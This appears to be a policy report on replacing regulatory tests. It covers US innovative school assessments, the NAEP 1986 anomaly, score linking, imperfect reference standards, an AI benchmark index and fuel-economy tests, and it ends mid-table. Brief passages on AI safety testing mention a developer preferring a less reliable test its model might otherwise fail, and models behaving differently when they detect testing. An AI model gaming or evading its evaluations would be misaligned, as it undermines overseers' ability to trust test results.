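From 2018 to 2020 the Department approved six new testing systems in five states. *Evaluating the Federal Innovative Assessment Demonstration Authority* (Troppe, Osowski and colleagues, 2023) compared the designs of the first five systems. All five designs included short tests during the school year, so that teachers would have results in time to use them.

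| System | Tests planned for each year | Timing | What would count in judging schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, PACE | Classroom tasks, number varies | Teachers decide | All the tasks |
| Louisiana, humanities test | Three short tests and a final one | Fixed periods | All four tests |
| North Carolina, Personalized Assessment Tool | Three short tests and a final one | Fixed periods | The final test only |
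| Georgia, MAP Partnership | Three tests | Fixed periods | All three tests |
| Georgia, Navvy | Short tests, number varies | Districts decide | All the tests |

New Hampshire made the most radical change. In its Performance Assessment of Competency Education, or PACE, pupils completed projects and presentations that teachers built into ordinary lessons and scored themselves. The state had used PACE for accountability in some districts since 2014–15 under an earlier federal waiver. PACE ran in 15 districts in 2018–19 and added none the next year. Officials reported that some districts did not feel ready for the new practices or the extra time they took. The state paused PACE in 2020–21 and left the federal programme in 2022.

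Louisiana wanted to test reading with books that pupils had studied in class. Reading tests usually use an unfamiliar passage, which can favour pupils who already know about its subject. For instance, a text on how a composer chooses chords is easier for a child who plays in the school band. The state also hoped to merge its English and social studies tests, according to *Lessons Learned in Innovating Louisiana's Educational Assessment Program* (2023). The Louisiana Administrative Code lists the resulting test as an English test, in grade 7 from autumn 2021 and in grades 6 to 8 from autumn 2022.

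KnowledgeWorks' *Clearing the Path for Assessment Innovation* (2023) reports that teachers liked the closer link between lessons and test. But every curriculum needed its own version of the test. By late 2023 Louisiana had tried out two versions and was working out how many more it could afford. The U.S. Department of Education's programme page lists neither a withdrawal by Louisiana nor a progress report from the state after September 2023. Louisiana's permission, granted in July 2018, would normally have run out by mid-2025, even with the two-year extension.

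**Georgia** entered two systems and planned to pick one for the whole state. Navvy could test a single standard at a time and gave pupils several attempts at it. The MAP Partnership's tests were adaptive, so the computer chose harder or easier questions depending on a pupil's earlier answers. Georgia also required each system to be shown to be comparable to the state test before any pupil could skip that test. Districts therefore had to give both tests for at least a year, and went without the programme's main benefit at the start. By mid-2021 neither system had a finished specification of what its tests would measure. In February 2023 Georgia told the Department that it would withdraw both systems.

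**North Carolina** changed less. Its pupils take three short "check-ins" during the year, and the results determine which of three versions of the year-end test each pupil takes. The state hired the Center for Assessment, a non-profit that advises states on testing, to evaluate the work. *Evaluation of North Carolina's Innovative Assessment Demonstration Authority (IADA)* (Brandt, 2024) found the state on track to use the whole system in grades 3 to 8 in 2024–25, a year later than first planned. The new year-end test already counted in four grades in spring 2024, with scores comparable to those of the old test.

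North Carolina had also planned to report during the year whether a pupil was on course for the grade's target, but officials dropped the plan because they feared it would spoil the check-ins as a teaching tool. Even without these reports, the six principals Brandt interviewed said schools generally treated the check-ins as formal practice for the year-end test. For pupils, the new system looks much like the old one. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *Statewide Administration of the Testing Program* (2025) still lists "end-of-grade tests" in reading and mathematics for grades 3 to 8, in the last ten days of the 2025–26 school year.

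**Massachusetts** joined in April 2020 to develop science tasks that pupils do on a computer. It was still taking part in 2023, and the Department's page shows no withdrawal.

### The federal evaluation

In April 2023, Troppe and colleagues published the report that Congress had required before the programme could grow beyond seven states. They read the states' applications and their yearly reports up to 2020–21, and interviewed officials in late 2020. They then judged how far each of the first five systems had progressed through six stages, from initial planning to statewide expansion.

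Only PACE was clearly ready at the start to run a complete test within a year. Navvy was close, but it had no procedure for combining a pupil's short tests into a final result. Louisiana and North Carolina did not have enough test questions. The Department was partly responsible, because it expected a complete test in the first year but approved applications that set that year aside for planning.

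Two or three years into the programme, PACE was still the only system to have run a complete test, and none of the five could show that it had trained most of its teachers. Some systems even appeared to have regressed, but Troppe and colleagues warn against reading much into that, since states may have described their progress more optimistically when they applied.

The evidence stops in the middle of the pandemic, so it is a poor guide to how the programme would work in ordinary years. A second study was to follow the states for longer, add Massachusetts and examine how innovative the new tests were. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Evaluation of Title I State Assessment Pilots* records that the contract was cancelled in February 2025 but does not indicate whether anything more will be published. The contract was worth 3.6 million dollars, while the programme itself gave the states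 no money.

### The argument over comparability

Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment supported the programme at first but came to doubt that it could work. In the center's *An Education Innovator's Dilemma*, he blames the comparability rule and the requirement to expand statewide.

The case against comparability is that a difference in results can be a sign that a new test is working. A state may want to measure skills that the old test leaves out, such as speaking or extended research, or to examine the same material in more depth. If the new test succeeds, some pupils who did badly on the old one should do well on it, and some who did well should do worse. Robert Brennan, one of the measurement specialists the Center brought together in 2016 to advise the Department, said, "Perfect agreement would be an indication of failure." A state that wants to be sure of passing the comparability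 check has a reason to design a test close to the one it already has.

The rule's effect depends on how strictly the Department applies it, and the regulation sets no threshold. Marion, drawing on the Center's experience with PACE, thought it would be enough for similar percentages of pupils to reach proficiency on both tests. That is a loose requirement, because the percentages can match even if many pupils pass one test and fail the other. A state would therefore have some room to measure new things.

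On the requirement to expand statewide, Marion argued that states such as New Hampshire wanted to change teaching as well as testing, and that teachers would not change how they teach just because the state told them to. More than eight years after states began adopting the Common Core, even the enthusiastic ones were still far from fully implementing it. Marion expected the five-to-seven-year limit either to make the programme fail or to push states towards "much more modest reforms".

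In the Center for Assessment's *Perfect Test Comparability Is a Sign of Failure* (2023), Marion proposed that states show that the new test measures their content standards well, instead of having to match its results to those of the old test. He pointed out that a similar rule already applies to a state that replaces its test all at once. That state submits the new test for federal review but does not have to prove that the scores are comparable with the old ones. States that wanted to try a test in a few districts first therefore faced a stricter rule than those that switched all at once.

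All4Ed (2023), an education advocacy group, told the Department that this difference was justified. After an overnight switch, all pupils in a state take the same test again. In a trial under the waiver, two tests run side by side for five years or more, and the state must use both to decide which schools need extra help and money. If proficiency were easier to reach on one of them, schools would be treated unfairly for years. All4Ed took "comparable" to mean that officials can compare the results, and thought a pupil's result could differ between the two tests. It wanted shorter trials so that any unfairness would end sooner.

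All4Ed has the stronger argument on fairness between schools. Two tests can cover the same standards equally well but require different levels of performance for "proficient", and Marion's proposal would not prevent this. But All4Ed's argument applies only while both tests count towards the same decisions. If the trial schools' results did not count for a few years, the state would have much less need to match them to the old test.

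### Other reasons why the trials stalled

The interviews with state officials provide little evidence that comparability was the main obstacle. Recruiting districts, coordinating the work, and developing the tests or the materials to go with them were each a problem for four of the five systems. Troppe and colleagues do not list comparability among their categories of difficulty. It might have come up later, since only New Hampshire had got far enough to compare real results.

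New Hampshire seems to have managed the comparison. It looked at the same pupils' results on the state reading test in grade 3 and on PACE in grade 4, and reported "remarkable consistency". Its trial stalled because no further districts joined. Georgia is the best example of the comparability rule causing delay, but the state had made the federal rule stricter.

The pandemic hurt all five systems. Schools cancelled the spring 2020 tests, a data contractor in New Hampshire went out of business, and budget cuts in Georgia reduced technical help for both of the state's systems. But the pandemic can't explain all of their problems. New Hampshire had already failed to add districts for the 2019–20 school year, which began months before the closures, and North Carolina continued after losing a year.

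Money was a problem from the start, because a state has to pay for its old test while it builds the new one. All4Ed considered funding an even more critical need than flexibility. Federal grants for testing were worth 390 million dollars in 2022, but states also needed them for their existing tests, and only 29 million dollars was for competitive grants. In 2020 the Department used some of the competitive money to encourage states to join the programme. Texas and Nebraska received about 3 million dollars each, but neither appears on the Department's list of applicants, so grants of that size were evidently not enough to persuade them.

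Most of the first designs were also far from finished, so they do not meet the first condition for lock-in, that a better test exists and is ready for use. PACE comes closest. It was running, it had committed supporters, and the law required it to spread across the state by a deadline. But many New Hampshire districts did not want it, at least given how much time it took, and it is hard to call a test locked in when schools turn down the alternative.

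Marion's prediction about the statewide duty holds up better than his argument about comparability. Under PACE, teachers had to change the way they worked, and the program never expanded beyond its first districts. North Carolina kept the year-end test, made it adaptive, and was able to extend it statewide. Federal law already allowed any state to use an adaptive test, so North Carolina needed the waiver only to introduce its version gradually.

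### The changes of November 2023 and what followed

In November 2023 the U.S. Department of Education (2023) relaxed the programme as far as it thought the statute allowed. It lifted the seven-state cap, although only five states had ever taken part. States could now ask for advice before submitting a full application, and the Department reminded them that it could extend a trial beyond seven years if the state was making progress.

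The most important change concerned comparability. The Department explained that proficiency results did not have to match exactly and that states did not have to compare individual scores. It suggested that a state could show that both tests followed its content standards and sorted pupils consistently into levels such as "proficient". Marion had proposed something close to the content standards part. A state could also prepare new, more demanding levels during the trial and switch to them once every pupil was taking the new test.

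The U.S. Department of Education's *Future of the IADA* (2023) recorded no applicants in 2021. After the changes, the Department approved two states in almost three years, Missouri in July 2025 and Kansas in 2026, compared with five between 2018 and 2020. The slow response suggests that the comparability rule was not the main barrier keeping states from applying, though it does not prove it. New tests take years to develop, and the Department could not remove the duty to go statewide or give the programme its own budget.

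In 2023 Missouri allowed 20 districts to replace the state test with tests of pupils' growth as the state's measure of their achievement. The Affton School District explained that these districts would still have to give the old test until Washington approved a waiver. The state then used a $1 million federal grant to plan a new test made up of short modules, which teachers can give when a class is ready. Missouri was the only state to win approval in 2025, according to the Missouri Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Missouri Chosen to Pilot Innovative Statewide Assessment Program* (2025).

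About 200 pupils took part in the first trial, which ended in March 2026, and their teachers had the results within a day or two. Hanshaw, a reporter for the Missouri Independent, writes that the state plans to test 6,000 pupils the following year and everyone in grades 3 to 8 by 2028–29. The state's education commissioner, Karla Eslinger, told the board of education that the new test "is still assessing the same thing". Marion expected the rules to encourage this sort of modest reform, although teachers might reasonably think such quick results are worth the trouble.

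Meanwhile, Missouri's politicians were preparing to rely more heavily on test scores. A bill before the legislature would have given every school a grade from A to F, with 75 per cent of the points coming from tests. One Republican senator, a former teacher, objected that the existing test was too flawed for this and hoped the new one would be better. Others want to keep the old format. In *Missouri's next step on education testing*, Syverson (2026) welcomed the new test for the information it provides during the year but opposed using it to replace year-end tests.

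Kansas will begin its pilot with six districts in 2026–27 and add more each year, according to the Little Apple Post's *USD 475 part of new pilot approach to statewide assessment and accountability* (2026). Pupils there will take a short test every quarter, and schools will get the results within 72 hours of the end of each testing period. The Kansas State Department of Education had separately asked for three ordinary waivers from federal school accountability rules, none of which would change the test. One would delay naming schools that need support until as late as 2028–29.

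### States that changed their tests without the programme

Tests spread over the school year, often called through-year tests, have become popular well beyond these states. Education First's *Innovations in Assessment* examined 18 such designs in 13 states, including Florida and Montana. Only three states with an active waiver at the time were working on a through-year test, so at least ten of the 13 were doing so without an active waiver.

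States could instead use the ordinary rule that accepts several shorter tests with one overall score, which Education First describes as a separate legal route. The state develops the test and submits it for the usual federal review, but pupils may have to take both the old and new tests while the state tries out the new one. Montana avoided this with a one-year waiver for its changeover. All4Ed points out that the Department has granted such waivers before without requiring proof of comparability, because the old and new tests do not have to run side by side for years. It recommended combining a one-year waiver with a development grant as an alternative to the whole programme.

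The act makes a separate exception for high schools. By late 2023, Mississippi, North Dakota and Oklahoma had permission to let districts replace the state test with a nationally recognised one. These states did have to show that the tests were comparable, using the same combination of matching content and consistent levels that the Department later suggested for the innovative tests.

All these routes lead to another test that gives every pupil a result the federal government can use for accountability. In 2020 Hawaii applied to the programme with a plan to shorten its year-end test and add tasks for teachers to use in class. It reasoned that the two together would satisfy the law. KnowledgeWorks reports that the Department insisted that the year-end test meet every requirement by itself, and rejected the application. Hawaii then developed the classroom tasks with federal grants. Because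 the tasks do not count for federal purposes, the state has more freedom in designing them.

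## How a new test is statistically linked to an old one

A regulator who replaces a long-running test must decide what to do with the old scores. Linking is a family of statistical methods that put the scores of two tests on one scale, which can let the record continue after the test changes. This removes one drawback of switching. Officials at the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the sample-based federal school test, encountered the limits of linking in 1987, when they compiled the results of the 1986 reading test.

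### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP had tracked the reading of 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds since 1971, and by 1984 their scores had improved, though the gains had levelled off in the 1980s. In 1986, scores fell steeply at ages 9 and 17 but rose slightly at 13. The 17-year-olds' average dropped by about two years of normal growth. Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, said in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) that if the fall were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". State officials and test publishers had seen no similar drop on their own tests.

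NAEP held back its report on reading trends and looked for a fault. It had reused questions from 1984 but had changed much else about the assessment. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) included a new definition of age eligibility, a single testing period in the spring, and four subjects. In the new booklets, the old reading questions appeared in a different order and among different material.

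In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected that changes in the assessment had caused the anomaly, but could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data. Doing so would have required similar groups of pupils to take the old and new versions at the same time.

*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel appointed by the Education Department also blamed the test's design. The panel found that pupils had been tested 22 days earlier than in 1984 and had to answer more questions about their background. It also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. But one member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, believed the decline was real and pointed to the move away from phonics in the early grades. The panel's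 chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain such a drop.

In 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of pupils. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) give the full analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman's summary, *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, and by 1988 pupils were back at the 1984 level. Most of the apparent fall probably came from asking old questions in a new context. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) attributes it to many very small changes that added up, none of them large enough to have caused it alone. The investigators admitted that they did not fully understand the results, and NAEP left 1986 out of its trend. The investigators' maxim, "When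 measuring change, do not change the measure," is still famous among testing specialists.

By then NAEP had become more careful about changes. Its contract of October 1987 required field tests of any new design, and Lapointe conceded that this "slows down the pace of change". NAEP had also split the test in two after the 1986 assessment. The long-term trend test kept the same questions and procedures, while the main test could change with what schools taught. Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. In 1996 NAEP's governing board suggested that running both tests might be "impractical and unnecessary" and planned to make the main test the primary measure of trends. It dropped the plan after experts warned that the long record might be lost.

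NAEP kept the trend test because the record was valuable, even though the test's content dated from the mid-1980s. It also adopted a newer test, because it could pay for both. A regulator that bases a legal decision on one score is less able to use two tests.

Keeping a test unchanged does not make its scores fully comparable over time. Kolen recounts that a NAEP science question about acid rain became easier over the years, presumably because the subject was in the news.

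### Common test-takers and common questions

To link two tests, statisticians need something the tests share. The simplest choice is a group that takes both. Alternatively, they can split a large group at random and give each half a different test, so any difference in average scores should come from the tests.

If the two groups may differ in ability, both can take a short third test, called an anchor. Suppose one group averages 60 on the old test and 12 on the anchor, and another averages 55 on the new test and 14 on the anchor. The second group is stronger, so the 5-point gap between 60 and 55 understates how much harder the new test is. If each anchor point is worth 2.5 points on the old test, the second group would have averaged 65 on the old test, so the new test is 10 points harder. Questions that appear in both tests can also serve as the anchor, in place of a separate test.

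Once there is a common group, the simplest conversion is a linear link. It matches the average and the spread of the two sets of scores. With $x$ for a score on the new test, $\mu$ for an average and $\sigma$ for a standard deviation, the equivalent score on the old test is

$$y = \mu_{\text{old}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,(x - \mu_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose a regulator runs the same AI models on both tests. The models average 60 on the old test, with a standard deviation of 10, and 40 on the new one, with a standard deviation of 8. A score of 48 on the new test is one standard deviation above average, so it corresponds to 70 on the old test. A legal limit of 75 on the old test corresponds to $40 + \frac{8}{10} \times 15 = 52$ on the new one.

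Large testing programmes, including NAEP, often use item response theory instead, which works question by question. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. With $a = 1$, someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73 per cent if their ability is one unit higher and falls to 27 per cent if it is one unit lower. Once statisticians have estimated the difficulty of each question in a large pool, they can build a test from any selection of those questions and report results on the same scale.

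The formula also shows how an anomaly like that of 1986 can arise. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Suppose pupils with an ability of 1 answer a question of difficulty 0, and a new booklet makes the question 0.2 harder. Their success rate falls from 73 to 69 per cent. An analyst who assumes the difficulty is still 0 will conclude that ability has dropped to 0.8. The reused questions were supposed to keep the scale fixed, so if they became harder, the pupils would have appeared less able.

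### Equating and weaker links

The linear formula can convert any list of numbers into any other, such as pupils' heights into spelling marks, so how to interpret the result depends on how similar the tests are.

Equating is the strongest form of linking. It makes the scores of two versions of a test interchangeable for any purpose (Moses, 2025, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*). According to the National Research Council, both versions must follow the same blueprint, be about equally hard and equally reliable, be given under the same conditions, and serve the same uses. A test-taker should then have no reason to prefer either one. If one version is less reliable, a weak candidate should choose it, because random error gives them a better chance of passing. A developer who expected its model to fail a safety test would have the same reason to prefer the less reliable version.

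A linear link between two different tests aligns their scores only for the group that supplied the data. Prediction, another kind of link, gives different answers. If the correlation between the two tests in the regulator's example is 0.8, the best guess for the old-test score of a model with 48 on the new test is $60 + 0.8 \times 10 = 68$, whereas the linear link gives 70. Predicting back from 68 gives about 45 on the new test, not 48, so a regulator cannot use prediction to find a pair of equivalent limits.

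Weaker links can still be useful. When Virginia changed from one commercial school test to another in 1997, a sample of pupils took both. In eighth-grade mathematics, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81 for 596 pupils. The link predicted the state's later results well, but individual districts' results differed substantially from the predictions. In some subjects, the two tests' content differed so much that the state did not consider a link meaningful.

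Croft (2022), in *Why Aren't States Innovating in Student Assessments?*, reads the comparability rule for innovative school tests as requiring something close to equating, with results "similar enough to be interchangeable".

### Why agreement with the old test is a poor standard

Suppose the old test correctly classifies 90 of 100 AI systems as safe or unsafe. A perfect new test would agree with it on those 90 and disagree on the other 10. A new test that repeats all 10 of the old test's errors and adds one of its own would agree with it on 99.

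If two tests make their errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. For two tests that are each 90 per cent accurate, this happens in

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

or 82 per cent of cases.

| New test | Classifies correctly | Agrees with the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Very good, independent errors | 95% | 86% |
| As good as the old test, independent errors | 90% | 82% |
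| Near-copy with one extra error | 89% | 99% |

A rule requiring 95 per cent agreement with the old test would reject every test in this table except the near-copy, which is the only one worse than the old test. A new test that passes can correct at most five of the old test's ten errors, so its accuracy cannot exceed 95 per cent. If the rule required 99 per cent agreement, the limit would be 91 per cent.

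A lower threshold, such as 80 per cent agreement, does less harm because every perfect test would meet it and very bad ones would still fail. A test that agreed with the incumbent only 60 per cent of the time could be right in at most 70 per cent of cases. Agreement can therefore serve as a rough check if the threshold is no higher than the incumbent's own accuracy, but it cannot show which of two decent tests is better.

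Medicine has long faced this problem. An old draft guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, said that where there is no accepted way to establish the truth, the aim is to show that a new laboratory test agrees with its predecessor. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* points out that comparison with an imperfect standard is most misleading when the new test is supposed to be much better. *Methodological challenges in appraising evidence on diagnostic testing for WHO guidelines* reports that newer tests for hepatitis B and C often came out as inferior to the standard test, even though there was often no clear reference for judging the standard test itself. The evidence was generally weak, but the guideline group accepted strong recommendations for the standard test.

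One remedy is to correct for the old test's known errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares three methods of this kind, which assume that the two tests err independently. In the simple case above, the new test's accuracy would be

$$\frac{\text{agreement} - 0.1}{0.8}$$

Agreement of 82 per cent gives an accuracy of 90 per cent, and agreement of 90 per cent gives 100. The near-copy's 99 per cent gives 111 per cent, which is impossible, so its errors are not independent. Two AI tests that draw on similar questions or use the same model as a grader could easily share errors, so a regulator should not assume independence.

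Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When should a new test become the current reference standard?*, propose a better criterion. They would check the cases where the two tests disagree against a "fair umpire", meaning further evidence that is not biased towards either test. The umpire can be another test or what later happens to the patient, and it does not have to be perfect. An umpire that is right 80 per cent of the time will agree with the perfect new test in about 8 of its 10 disagreements with the incumbent, and with the equally good test in about 9 of its 18.

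For AI, the standard for judging the two tests could be a slower and more thorough expert examination, or a set of models in which researchers have deliberately planted a dangerous behaviour. Incidents after release are also evidence, but they can't reveal the old test's false alarms if models that fail it are kept off the market, because nobody will observe that those models would have been harmless. Waiting for outcomes is no use for rare catastrophes.

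Even medicine has no settled procedure for replacing one reference standard with another. For their August 2026 review, *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that dealt with how to establish a new standard. They recommend asking, as the last step, whether adopting the new test would improve patients' care. For a regulator, the equivalent question is whether the new test leads to better decisions about AI systems.

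### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins AI benchmarks

AI researchers have a strong reason to link tests, because most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles item response theory with a whole benchmark in the place of each question. It predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

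$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models that have never taken the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models connect them.

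The formula depends only on differences, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. The paper fixes both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an early language benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts scores on WinoGrande of 85 per cent for GPT-4o and 93 per cent for GPT-5, a small gap because the benchmark is nearly saturated. On a benchmark of difficulty 2 with the same slope, it predicts 44 and 66 per cent. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the published index uses more convenient numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

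This lets Epoch add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate without restarting the record. The method works reasonably well, with predictions that account for about 81 per cent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Capability on this scale also predicts a separate measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, better than most single benchmarks do.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and chose the assumption for simplicity. The method also uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Many of the scores come from outside sources that tested models with different software and settings. Given what happened in 1986, this is a reason to doubt that small changes in the index are real.

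### Where linking fails

Two tests are in some ways easier to link with AI models than with pupils. A pupil who takes both tests may get tired or learn from the first one, but a tester can start a model afresh each time. It is difficult to find enough models with useful scores on both tests. Developers withdraw old models, and running them again costs money. The evaluation group METR had to deal with a break between old and new scores when it changed its set of tasks.

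Two sets of benchmarks cannot be linked if they have no models in common. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty in one set would not change any predicted score. The fitting program would still produce a single answer, because it pulls estimates toward zero, but that answer would not show which set of models was better. A few shared models are not enough if they all score near zero on the new benchmark. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

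Linking also fails when the tests require different abilities. Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. A formula for converting scores between the two benchmarks would therefore be wrong for Gemini if it were based mainly on Claude models. Similarly, when researchers linked North Carolina's mathematics test for pupils to NAEP, they had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups.

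Even a good statistical link between two tests can become inaccurate over time. In the early 1970s the US government spent a million dollars linking eight commercial reading tests, but the tests had changed by the time the results came out, so the results were already obsolete. Score inflation also makes an old conversion between a state test and NAEP wrong. If a law required one AI benchmark and developers trained their models for it, its links to every other benchmark would become inaccurate in the same way.

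Linking is hardest when the new test measures something the old one never did. Suppose a regulator has years of scores on chemistry questions and now wants to know whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. It could run the same models on both tests and calculate a linear link, but the converted scores would not show how past models would have behaved. The regulator would have to run the old models on the new test, if those models still exist, or accept that the new record starts now.

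## Vehicle tests: one kept since 1975, one replaced in 2017

The United States and the European Union both regulate the fuel use of new cars through a laboratory test, and both tests came to give better results than drivers got on the road. The EU began to replace its test in 2017. The US agency still bases compliance figures on the procedures of model year 1975, although it has used a more realistic method for the figures it gives consumers since the 2008 models.

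### The American test

The Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) programme requires the cars a manufacturer makes for the US market in a given year to reach a minimum average number of miles per gallon. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the standard, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is responsible for measuring fuel economy. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers while its driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, called a driving cycle.

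EPA's *Fuel Economy Labeling of Motor Vehicles* (2006) describes the two cycles. The city cycle dates from the mid-1960s and imitates a commute in Los Angeles. It covers about 11 miles and averages 21 mph, with stops and a cold start. The highway cycle, from 1974, covers about 10 miles at just under 50 mph and never exceeds 60, because the national speed limit was then 55. Both tests run at 75°F with the air conditioning off. Neither includes acceleration above 3.3 mph per second, because the test rollers of the time could not handle more, although drivers on real roads reach 11 or 12 mph per second.

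The U.S. Code requires EPA to measure the fuel economy of passenger cars with the procedures it used for model year 1975, "or procedures that give comparable results". Those procedures weight city driving at 55 per cent and highway driving at 45 per cent. The requirement exempts the window sticker that tells buyers what mileage to expect.

### Why the label changed and compliance did not

EPA first corrected the label in the mid-1980s, when it began to take 10 per cent off the city result and 22 per cent off the highway result. By the 2000s the label was again too optimistic. About 28 per cent of driving was at speeds above 60 mph, and only about a fifth took place between 70 and 80°F. In 2005 Congress told EPA to allow for higher speeds, faster acceleration, temperature and air conditioning. EPA responded with a method that combines five tests:

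| Test | Driving it represents | Top speed | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| City cycle | Urban stop-and-go | 58 mph | 75°F |
| Highway cycle | Rural roads | 60 mph | 75°F |
| US06 | Fast and aggressive driving | 80 mph | 75°F |
| SC03 | Driving with air conditioning | 55 mph | 95°F |
| Cold city cycle | City driving in winter | 58 mph | 20°F |

The EPA weights the results by how common each kind of driving is, then subtracts another 9.5 per cent for wind, hills and other conditions that a laboratory can't reproduce.

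EPA had introduced the last three tests in the 1990s to measure pollution, after finding that manufacturers often designed their emission controls for the city cycle and neglected other conditions. Manufacturers therefore knew how to run them, though not for every model. To give them time to prepare, EPA let them estimate the new label figures with a formula until the 2011 models. It also promised to re-examine the five-test method every few years.

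The difference between the two official figures is large. Take an illustrative car that gets 30 mpg on the city cycle and 40 on the highway cycle. Its compliance figure is

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{0.55}{30} + \dfrac{0.45}{40}} \approx 33.8 \text{ mpg}$$

The 1980s corrections reduce the label figures to 27 mpg in the city and 31.2 mpg on the highway. EPA expected the five-test method to lower these by a further 12 per cent and 8 per cent respectively, on average, which gives 23.8 and 28.7 mpg. With the same weights, the combined label figure is 25.8 mpg, or 24 per cent below the compliance figure. NHTSA (2022) similarly said that real-world fuel economy is generally 20 to 30 per cent below the level its standards require.

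EPA kept the old compliance test because of the 1975 clause. Like the comparability rule for innovative school tests, the clause allows a new test only if its results are comparable to the old test's. EPA could try to meet this condition by scaling up the five-test results until the average car scored as before, but results change by different amounts for different cars. EPA expected city figures to drop by 20 to 30 per cent for hybrids and by about 12 per cent for the average vehicle. If a hybrid's figure drops by 25 per cent, a multiplier that restores the average car would still leave the hybrid about 15 per cent below its old city result. The clause does not define "comparable", so it is unclear whether that would be close enough.

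This is a clearer case of lock-in than anything in the school system. A better test exists and the government uses it on the same cars, but EPA has given a legal reason for not using it for compliance. EPA changed the method where the law allowed it, as it did for the label.

Convenience, as well as the statute, probably keeps the old test in place. The clause covers only passenger cars, so EPA could in principle measure light trucks, such as pickups and minivans, differently, but it uses the same two cycles for them. A separate test would force NHTSA to recalculate the truck standards and manufacturers to work with two kinds of figures.

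The old test also does less harm than a gap of 24 per cent suggests. If every car's figure were too high by the same proportion, NHTSA could correct for this by setting a higher standard. The harm comes from differences between cars, and from design changes that save fuel on the two cycles but not on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research institute that compares official and real fuel use, concluded in 2017 that the gap had grown much less in the US than in Europe. According to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, the ICCT also judged that the American label showed buyers average consumption very accurately.

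### The American rule in 2026

The two cycles also don't measure the savings from some equipment that reduces fuel use on the road, such as efficient air conditioning and exterior lighting. EPA compensated by letting manufacturers claim extra credit for this equipment. In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), NHTSA criticized the credits for spreading technologies with uncertain real-world benefits and proposed to set its standards without counting them. EPA was already phasing out most kinds of credit by model year 2033, but neither agency's change would replace the two cycles.

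In September 2026, NHTSA signed the final version, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026) reports that the new standards should produce an average of 34.9 mpg by model year 2031, instead of the 50.4 mpg regulators had earlier projected. Manufacturers that miss the standards no longer face fines. Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* reports that environmental groups are preparing to challenge the standards in court.

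The government removed the penalties but kept the test, as it did with No Child Left Behind. The rule amends NHTSA's regulations but not EPA's testing regulations, and the 1975 clause was still in the U.S. Code in late November 2026.

### The gap between laboratory and road in Europe

Europe's old test, the New European Driving Cycle, lasted about 20 minutes and consisted mostly of gentle acceleration and steady speeds. The EU adopted limits on cars' carbon dioxide emissions in 2009 and used this test to enforce them. These emissions depend directly on the fuel a car burns, so the test also measured fuel consumption.

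ICCT has tracked the difference between official and real emissions in a long series of studies. Much of its data comes from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record their mileage and the fuel they buy. The latest study, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, adds readings from fuel meters inside about 8 million cars. The table shows by how much real emissions exceeded the official figures, leaving out plug-in hybrids:

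| Year of registration | Official test | Gap from drivers' records | Gap from on-board meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 4% | – |
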